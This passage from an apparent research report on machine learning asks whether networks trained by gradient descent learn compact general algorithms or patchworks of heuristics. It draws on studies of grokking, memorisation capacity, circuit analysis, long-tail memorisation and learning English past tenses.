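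A hand-built network can represent the function y = k|x| in a unified way, with a single weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero. If k starts at 1, training on positive x towards a slope of 1.2 can change both sides together, and training back to 1 restores both. Networks trained from scratch on the same function showed substantially more forgetting. Lehman and Stanley found the same difference between evolved and trained image networks. Training new networks to imitate the unified representations also reduced forgetting.

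This is better evidence against entanglement than against separate rules. If a network used unrelated weights for the slopes on the left and right, its rule for the slope would be fractured, but training on the right would not make it forget the left. The variations were also chosen to suit the unified networks, and Lehman and Stanley report that a large enough change in slope can break even those.

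Sheppard and colleagues tried to produce unified representations by gradient descent, using the reconstruction penalty that also sped up grokking. A network trained with the penalty to draw a Picbreeder butterfly produced nearly the same image as one trained without it, but its hidden patterns followed the butterfly's structure more closely.

Gradient descent can therefore find more regular networks, even for a single image, when the objective rewards regularity. The disorder in the skull network thus seems less likely to be a fixed property of gradient descent. However, the tidier patterns are partly expected, because the penalty directly favours regular activations. The faster grokking is stronger evidence that this regularity is useful.

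### Whether large networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is much more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers have misread the best-known examples of networks packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers believe that networks do this when they run out of room.

The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, contained almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

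In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one function.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining clutter to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The things it detects look unrelated at the end of training, but they make sense to someone who watched it develop.

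If this holds up, it weakens the case that large networks are badly entangled. It is much weaker evidence on whether they are fractured, because a neuron with one clear function can still implement just one of many narrow rules. For example, Nikankin and colleagues' detector for results between 150 and 180 and a table of last digits are both easy to interpret, but both are narrow. Sheppard and colleagues likewise argue that describing a representation is different from judging how good it is.

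Recursive generalization is also consistent with gradient descent favouring either compact general algorithms or accumulations of shallow heuristics. The "do it yourself" neuron extended an old detector to a new case with the same meaning, which is a kind of unification, but it did so by adding a case, much as a patch would.

### Copies of one procedure or different rules

A network that has several mechanisms where one would do may hold copies of the same procedure, like the duplicate states in van Rossem and Saxe's streaming-parity networks, rather than different rules. Copies waste space, but each one still works on new inputs, whereas different rules can fail on inputs that none of them covers.

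Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* how easily researchers can confuse the two. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and must continue with D. They grouped the tokens by frequency, from common to rare, and used an automated method to find the circuit for each group.

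The 75 extracted circuits had different connections, but much of this variety came from the search method, since even repeated searches on the same group found different circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, but the models did not seem to handle these tokens by a separate mechanism. Connections found only for one group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between groups.

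Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. They could still miss very small differences in the Pythia models, or specialisation inside a single component.

Swapping parts between cases is therefore more informative than comparing how circuits look. It's also more informative than removing parts, because removing part of a single algorithm can damage particular cases too. For example, Feucht and colleagues found two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even. Removing both shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, although those neurons belong to the same scheme as the rest.

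Llama's adder passes the swapping test across months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The trained skull network seems closer to a patchwork, since changing a weight rarely affects both sides in the same way. In Lehman and Stanley's simpler example, which also suggests a patchwork, most networks trained from scratch on y = |x| fit the curve within the training interval but don't continue it systematically outside. If the two sides were copies of one rule for distance from zero, both should continue the curve.

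## Model capacity, data volume and training on each example once

A network can keep separate rules only while it has room for them. This suggests an argument for compact algorithms:

1. A network can store only a limited number of bits.
2. Its training data contain far more.
3. It therefore can't store every answer, and has to use regularities that many examples share.
4. A general algorithm captures those regularities in the fewest bits, so training will find it.

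### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage on its own by training transformers on random data, which contain no regularities to learn. They drew each token from 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so a token takes 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. They then calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions saved in encoding the dataset. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity.

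Measured capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this gives

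capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

storage per token = 29 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

The model could store about 2.6 billion random tokens of 11 bits each, or less than 0.02% of its training tokens. Real text needs fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable, but not nearly few enough for the model to store all of it.

A model probably stores even less from a single pass through the data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements of 2 bits per parameter when a model sees each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it sees each fact 100 times. But developers often have to repeat scarce high-quality data, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), which cites evidence that up to about four passes work as well as new data.

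Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text. They counted as memorisation only the information a model stored about its training texts that a larger model, trained on much more text, could not predict. As the training set grew, this memorisation rose, then fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity. Loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached that capacity and fell rapidly beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. One theory they offer is that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples.

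This supports the third step of the argument but not the fourth. Their measure counts anything the larger model can also predict as generalisation, so a heuristic that works on many texts qualifies just as an algorithm does. They also say "grokking" begins when capacity fills, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data and did not observe a delayed change within one run.

### Capacity alone does not decide

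If networks generalise because they lack the capacity to memorise, those with spare capacity should memorise first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) tested this with two-layer transformers trained on half of all pairs in modular division. Training included strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly silences part of the network. The networks' capacity was only about 0.785 bits per parameter, so capacity depends on how a network is trained as well as on its size.

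With modulus 107, storing the training answers takes about 38,000 bits, or about 49,000 parameters, but at least one run in ten with 137,000 parameters generalised without delay. Across the moduli tested, the smallest networks learned neither the training pairs nor the unseen ones in the time allowed. Somewhat larger networks generalised at once, and grokking became consistent only in even larger ones.

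Song and Ye explain this by comparing two timescales. The memorisation timescale is the number of epochs a network needs to fit random answers containing as much information as the real training set. The generalisation timescale is the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs in the real task. If f is the dataset's size in bits as a share of the network's capacity, their fitted law for memorisation is

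epochs to memorise ≈ 12.068 · e^(11.109f)

| Share of capacity the dataset takes up | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 25% | 190 |
| 50% | 3,100 |

Doubling a network's size halves f, the fraction of its capacity that the dataset takes up. If f was one half before, memorising becomes about 16 times faster, but generalising becomes only about 2.2 times faster, according to a separate fit. Memorising therefore becomes faster than generalising as networks grow, and consistent grokking should begin near the size at which the two take equally long. Across ten moduli, the order of these predicted sizes matched the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly, although grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The predicted sizes were also more accurate than predictions based on capacity.

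The fits also imply an upper limit on the network sizes that grok. Once the dataset takes up little of a network's capacity, making the network larger hardly speeds up memorising, but generalising keeps getting faster and eventually catches up. The range between the lower and upper limits narrows as the modulus grows. In a separate fit of both laws, it disappears at a prime modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Above that, there should be no network size at which every run groks.

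The experiments roughly agreed. Some sizes still grokked in all ten runs at moduli 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes tried did so at 193, 197 or 199. Some individual runs grokked at those three larger moduli, including 30 of the 190 at 199.

The crossing point is only approximate. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on and accuracy on unseen pairs with dropout off, which makes memorising look slower than it was. With dropout off for both, the memorisation times on random answers would have been 2 to 14 times shorter. They also counted a delay of one epoch as grokking.

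Still, these networks did not have to exhaust their capacity before they generalised. The critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' theory depends on which circuit is more efficient, while Song and Ye's crossing depends on which solution the network reaches sooner. In small enough networks, the general solution can be both more efficient and quicker to reach.

### What changes when each example appears once

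If every batch contains new examples, memorising the answer to one doesn't lower the loss on later examples unless the same content comes up again. Grokking in its original form therefore can't occur, but progress can still be delayed.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers for at most one epoch on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, the networks had already begun to compute useful intermediate results. In the addition task, for example, a simple classifier could already read the carry bits from the network's activations.

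To check that the network used these features, they removed the direction that encoded the carry. This raised the loss on 16-bit addition from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing another feature, a bit of the first number, had no effect at that length but hurt performance on longer additions.

Naidu and colleagues suggest that a few correct carries don't prevent most errors, so the loss falls only once the parts work together. The earlier example of a circuit whose strength is the product of several weights faces the same obstacle. A long plateau therefore needn't mean that the network has memorised answers. But many of the early features became harder to read after the loss dropped, so the final networks may have used a different method from the one forming before the drop.

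Seeing each example once isn't necessarily the fastest way to learn a general solution either. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) found that, for the same number of training steps, models did better on three mathematical tasks when trained on small repeated datasets than on larger single-use ones. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the parity of 6 bits out of 20. A network trained on 16,384 examples learned the task in 1,500 steps, while one that used all 1,048,576 possible inputs at every step took more than 2,000 steps and about a hundred times the compute.

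They attribute this to chance imbalances in small samples, which speed up feature learning by making some layers grow faster than others. Initial training on random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit doesn't come from information about the task. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers largely removed the advantage of the smaller set.

### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

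Text repeats words and phrases even when no document appears twice, so a language model can still learn particular phrases before the rule behind them. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde et al., 2026) tested this on sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The study split the pairs by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

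On five kinds of grammar, a model with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on unseen phrases 100 to 900 training steps after it had reached 80% on the phrases it was trained on. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce this delay. The number of bits the model needed to encode the unseen phrases also fell mostly during the delay, as one would expect if the model was learning a pattern that covered them.

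The evidence for a switch from memorised phrases to a rule is only suggestive. The model had probably seen the same grammar in other phrases. Phrases that occur in the training text are also likely to contain more common words, and random splits don't control for this difference. The five kinds of grammar came from a benchmark with 67 datasets. The team excluded most of the datasets because the model learned them too early, or not well enough, to measure a delay.

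Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its data roughly once. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. A text could meet this criterion before the model had trained on it, so this isn't memorisation in the sense used here. Scores on related benchmark questions improved later. The model sends each input through a selection of smaller subnetworks, and the routes for different texts became more alike even after the loss on those texts had stopped falling.

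This fits a gradual move towards shared mechanisms, but we can't tell from shared routes what those mechanisms compute. Muckatira and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model before each benchmark test, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone.

### Compression without the algorithm

The fourth step of the argument fails because heuristics also compress data, as in the description-length account. A capacity of 29 billion bits is far too small for a table of all the answers in 15 trillion tokens of training data, but it could hold 29 million heuristics of 1,000 bits each.

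Training on unlimited data can still eliminate a heuristic that performs badly enough. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained transformers on an endless supply of generated documents. Each document assigned values to items, later replaced some of those values, and then included a query for an item's current value. The transformers first learned to copy the value at a fixed distance from the end, which could be right at most 6% to 33% of the time, depending on the set-up. In all 75 runs that Liao and Liang analysed, the network then learned to look up the item and reached at least 99.9% accuracy. In a set-up they excluded, four of five networks did not learn to do this within the training budget.

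Liao and Liang trained networks on documents in which two rules always agreed, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have ruled out either rule. An item's current value was both the latest one given and the one that appeared least often, which made "take the latest" and "take the rarest" equally accurate. To separate the rules, they edited test documents so that the old value became the rarest. In one set-up, the share of edits that moved the network towards the rarest value was 10%, 48% and 98% in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

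A heuristic can also persist when the data favour the full algorithm. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a calculation with two loops. The first loop replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd. Starting from 7, the first loop runs three times, giving 11, 17 and 26, and the second runs once, giving 13. They used about 300 million random examples from 500 billion possible inputs, so repeats were very rare.

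The networks learned the calculation one combination of loop lengths at a time, starting with the most common. When numbers were written in base 11, the network was nearly perfect on two combinations, which cover 37.5% of inputs, and less than 1% accurate on the rest. With bases 24 and 32, accuracy was 99.7% overall, but even the base-24 network got every input wrong when the first loop had to run 11 or more times.

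In over 90% of failures, the network did the right arithmetic with the wrong loop length. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the network doesn't rely on shallow shortcuts. Their conclusion is fair for the arithmetic within each case, which works on inputs the network has never seen. But the network had learned a list of cases, when the program needs only a rule for when to stop each loop. Each extra turn of either loop makes a case half as common, so the cases the network hasn't learned soon contribute very little to the loss.

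In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), Charton found a similar list where much more of the loss remained. The task was to find the largest number that divides two numbers of up to a million, with new examples throughout training. Euclid's algorithm solves it in a few lines by repeatedly taking remainders. The transformers instead learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divided both inputs. In base 10, the list contained only products of 2s and 5s, which can be checked from the inputs' last digits. When the correct answer was 15, the network output 5. It got only 13 of the answers from 1 to 100 right, but was correct on 84.7% of random pairs because small answers are much more common.

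The greatest common divisor of a random pair carries about 2.4 bits. Knowing which powers of 2 and 5 divide both numbers supplies about 1.3 of them, so the network's list of these divisors compresses the answers considerably. But it leaves about one bit per example unexplained, or a million bits for every million new examples. An ideal compressor would soon switch to Euclid's algorithm, which takes far fewer bits than that to write down. A four-layer network may be unable to carry out enough successive divisions, but it could at least have added more primes to its list. In base 1,000, one network did add the factor 3, after its loss had stayed flat for about 30 million examples.

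Model capacity made almost no difference to accuracy. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters correctly predicted the greatest common divisor for 93.3% of pairs, and one with 714 million parameters did so for 93.4%. Changing the training examples helped much more. When Charton included more small numbers, the base-10 network correctly predicted 48 of the divisors from 1 to 100, up from 13.

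## Whether natural tasks have a compact algorithm to find

Charton's transformers never learned Euclid's algorithm, but we know that this compact algorithm exists for their task. Nobody knows a compact algorithm for recognising birds in photographs or continuing a news article, and there may not be one. If there isn't, heuristics inside a network that does these things are evidence about the task rather than about gradient descent.

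### The case that the world follows rules

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman expects compact programs to exist because the world follows consistent rules. He relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. On this view, data about the world come from some program, and a learner can try to reconstruct an approximation of it. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method, does this by considering every program that fits the data and giving more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it, but Furman hypothesises that deep learning does something similar with a feasible amount of computation.

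Besides modular addition, Furman offers several other kinds of evidence, one of which is that networks of practical size work at all. The number of parameters needed to approximate an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a photograph can have a million pixels. But a reasonably small network can represent any function that a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can compute. So the functions people train networks on must be far from arbitrary.

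Furman cites an experiment in which the same image network generalised from real labels but could also fit random ones. According to Furman, a short program explains the real labels, but only a lookup table explains the random ones. Furman also points to InceptionV1, where a neuron that detects cars gets its input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many such detectors share the same edge detectors.

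This is good evidence that networks build complicated functions out of simpler parts, but *The Heuristics Hypothesis* describes networks in much the same way. A car detector that looks for wheels and windows is compositional, but it may still fail on a car seen from above. The two positions disagree about how long a full description of the network would be, and none of this evidence measures that.

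Furman acknowledges that the examples show only that networks can learn compositional solutions, not that they usually do or that training consistently prefers simple ones. Furman also notes that the hypothesis doesn't define what counts as a program inside a network. If the weights change smoothly from those of a network running program A to those of one running program B, there is no obvious point at which the mechanism switches. Nor has anyone explained how gradient descent could search the space of programs efficiently.

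Even if the world follows short rules, a task in it may not have a short solution. Simulating the world requires starting conditions as well as laws, and history adds a lot of detail. In principle, a complete simulation would explain why the past tense of "go" is "went", but only by running through the history of English, and the form is arbitrary to a learner that sees only text.

### Whether thinking has a common core

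In the online discussion *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry ask a similar question about thinking. Lucius suggests that fitting functions to data, preferring simple ones, may be enough for basic generality, and that people then pick up more advanced rules for what to think about next, such as formal logic. He doubts that there is "any kind of core pattern that unites all the fancy rules", and thinks they may just be good rules to use.

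Kaarel agrees that there is no final formula for thinking, and compares looking for one to looking for "the formula for mathematics". But Kaarel gives much less credit to anything like gradient descent, and more to language, logic, tools and working out how to think. Dmitry is more hopeful that researchers can explain networks through simple interactions at different scales, as physicists explain complex materials.

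These are opinions, some of them lightly held, but they separate the length of a learning method from the length of what it learns. Solomonoff induction, for example, takes a few lines to define but would arrive at a long program if the data required one. Even if Furman is right about how networks learn, they could still end up with a huge collection of unrelated rules.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

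*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that an accurate learner may need such a collection whatever its training method. The paper treats data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, each seen from different angles and in different settings. The learner can't predict a subpopulation's label well until it has seen an example from that subpopulation.

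If the subpopulations have a long tail of rare ones, many will appear exactly once in the training data. Some of these are outliers, so rare that they will probably never appear again. Others are atypical, with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and together they make up a substantial share of new data. A single example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a learner has to memorise the outliers too if it is to get the atypical ones right.

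One of Feldman's examples has only these two kinds. With n = 1,000, half the data come from 500 atypical subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 outliers, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. If the labels are yes or no, and the learner otherwise has to guess, the averages are roughly as follows:

| | Atypical | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations seen exactly once | 184 | 500 |
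| Share of new data they cover | 18.4% | 0.05% |
| Accuracy gained by memorising them | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

Almost all the benefit comes from 184 examples, but the learner has to store 684 to get it.

Feldman's theorem makes this general. For examples that appear once,

error ≥ best possible error + τ · (number of these examples that the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation,

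τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

In the example above, τ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates a more realistic case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, similar to the power laws of skill frequency in the quantization model. About 17% of the examples then appear once, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, guessing on those examples raises the error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%. But if no subpopulation had a frequency near 1/n, not memorising would add almost nothing to the error.

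Feldman defines memorisation more broadly than this report does. He counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right after training on that example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. Storing an atypical example also helps the model with other members of the same subpopulation, so the stored example acts as a very narrow heuristic. Only storing outliers is memorisation in this report's stricter sense.

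The theorem also doesn't prove that natural tasks lack compact algorithms. It applies only when the learner can't predict labels from the other examples, and Feldman notes that this can happen even when a simple rule exists, if that rule is too hard to compute from the data. In modular addition, a network that has found the trigonometric procedure doesn't need to store rare pairs.

Some evidence suggests that real data fit the theory. Differentially private training limits how much a model can depend on any one example. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers, although it also restricts learning in other ways. In later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised images from the training data reduced accuracy significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the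 theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts such tests as support.

### Learning a rule and storing facts

Many tasks need both a rule and a list of facts. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, work out when one model can handle both. Each input is a list of d random numbers. Its label follows a fixed linear rule with probability 1 − ε and is a coin flip with probability ε. The coin flips stand for arbitrary facts. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random, and the learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels it saw in training.

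A linear model can't fit both the rule and the facts well. If it had exactly the right weights for the rule, it would get half the facts wrong, and changing the weights to fit the facts would make its fit to the rule worse.

Kernel regression has spare capacity, and it can do better. It predicts from the similarity ρ between inputs, which is near 0 for unrelated inputs and 1 for identical ones. A simple kernel that shows the effect is

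K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

With d = 10,000, the similarity ρ between two random inputs typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The b term is therefore almost zero for two different inputs but has its full strength between an input and itself. It can correct the answer for one training example while barely affecting the others, much like a lookup table. The model learns the rule through the a term, which carries information from one input to another.

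Regularisation determines how much the model uses this table. For squared error, the penalty on the weights that gives the best accuracy on the rule is

λ = a · [ π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ] − b

or effectively zero if this is negative. When 10% of the labels are facts, the bracket is about 0.94. There are then three cases:

- If b is 0.94a, the best penalty is zero. The model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as this type of model can.
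- If b is smaller, the best accuracy on the rule requires a positive penalty, which makes the model forget some facts.
- If b is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the ideal balance gives an error of 20.8% on new inputs. The best possible method, which knows how the data arose but not the rule's weights, gets 20.1%. Once the training set is large enough, using 100 times as many examples divides the kernel model's error by 10 and the best method's by 100. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can match the best method's rate and still recall the facts.

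Learning the features seems to ease the conflict between learning a rule and memorising facts. In one test, the task was to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs while also memorising random labels for 1,228 photographs of cars. With random features, the final layer that best distinguished cats from dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With features from a trained four-layer network, it reproduced all of them. But cars look quite different from cats and dogs, which probably made the facts easier to keep separate from the rule.

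Stored facts can also be useful to a general procedure. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most were handwritten digits, but some were other characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately could add two of these characters that they had never seen together, provided they had memorised the training data. Strong weight decay prevented memorisation and made the networks much worse at adding these pairs.

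Weight decay therefore has a drawback that doesn't show up in modular addition, because here no general circuit can replace the memorised answers. Finding many stored facts in a network also doesn't show that the network lacks a compact rule.

### English past tenses

Linguists have argued about rules and exceptions since 1986, when Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce English past tenses. It learned regular and irregular verbs with a single mechanism and got about 67% of verb stems right, according to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025). Pinker and Prince replied that its systematic errors showed one mechanism couldn't handle both. Farné and colleagues' results count against that as a general claim, since a single model can learn a rule and store exceptions to it.

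Adding "-ed" to form the past tense is a heuristic by the definition used here, because it fails on "go". The complete solution is that rule plus a list of irregular verbs. Some of the list compresses, since "sing" and "ring" change in the same way, but "bring" doesn't follow them. The rule and list together are still far shorter than a table of every verb, so past tenses have a fairly compact algorithm. They are also an easier case than Feldman's, because many irregular verbs, such as "be", "have" and "go", are extremely common.

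Learning a rule can temporarily disrupt exceptions already learned. Children sometimes say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, found a similar pattern in networks that learned a wave with one exception, a section shifted upwards by 0.8. The networks' average shift reached about 0.65, fell to 0.43 as they learned the rest of the wave, and then approached 0.8. The fall was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the data and almost zero when they made up 40%. One of the four curves tested showed no fall, so the effect also depends on the rule.

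Getting real verbs right doesn't show which rule a network has learned. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* cites a 2019 study in which networks' treatment of invented verbs correlated only weakly with human judgements, at 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms. *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words* (2024) says it is unclear whether large language models learn grammar as people do or use some other set of rules.

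### Three reasons a compact algorithm may be absent

| Reason | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| None exists | Names of capital cities | More facts in the training data and room to store them |
| It takes too many steps for one pass through the network | Perfect chess | More layers or more passes |
| It exists and would fit, but training doesn't find it | Parity of many bits | Intermediate targets or a better order of examples |

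A short algorithm would play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result, but no computer could finish the calculation. Kaarel notes in a comment on the Solomonoff discussion that a function can have a small program without having a small circuit, because the program may run for a very long time. A single pass through a network is like a circuit in that it has a fixed number of steps. Furman cites theorems showing that some functions need exponentially many neurons in a shallow network but only a modest number in a deep one.

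A chess network therefore has to approximate. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network they studied looks ahead, which is a general procedure, but it can't look ahead to the end of most games, so it presumably judges positions by heuristics. Its use of heuristics doesn't show that gradient descent prefers them to a compact algorithm, because the network couldn't have run the exact algorithm.

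Parity is different because the solution is short and takes little computation. Suppose the answer is the parity of k bits out of n. Solving a set of linear equations identifies the right bits from slightly more than n examples. According to a comment on Furman's essay, the work for a neural network is close to n^k. With 100 bits, that is about a million for k = 3 and a trillion for k = 6. The same comment describes an experiment that used parity to combine the answers to several simple image tasks. Training failed at around four images, but it worked for up to 20 when each image had its own target.

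Dmitry argues that gradient descent only finds solutions it can reach through a series of small improvements. The most compact solution may not be reachable this way, in which case the network learns a different one.

The order of examples can matter even when the task is tiny. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to classify eight drawings of bugs, six of which followed a one-feature rule. They also trained one network on each person's sequence of 240 trials. With the examples in random order, 44% of people and 41% of networks ended up following both the rule and its two exceptions. When the exceptions were introduced gradually after the rule, these figures rose to 65% and 51%. The team added noise to the networks and tuned them to match human accuracy, so their similarity to people is partly built in, but the gradual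 order helped in 34 of the 35 network settings they tried.

Arithmetic includes more than one of these cases. Three-digit addition has a compact algorithm that needs few steps, so where language models rely on separate heuristics for it, training either didn't find the algorithm or favoured it too weakly. For Euclid's algorithm, one could test whether depth is the obstacle by adding layers or letting the model write out intermediate results. If the model still failed, one could train it on the steps themselves, as Minniti and colleagues did for writing out numbers.

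Showing that no compact algorithm exists is much harder. Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but produce outputs that look random. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no learner can find such a program in a reasonable time, so gradient descent does no better on this data than on a list of arbitrary facts. For recognising birds or continuing a news article, researchers have no candidate algorithm to build into a network or teach it step by step, so when a network uses heuristics for such a task, they can't yet tell whether it missed a compact algorithm.
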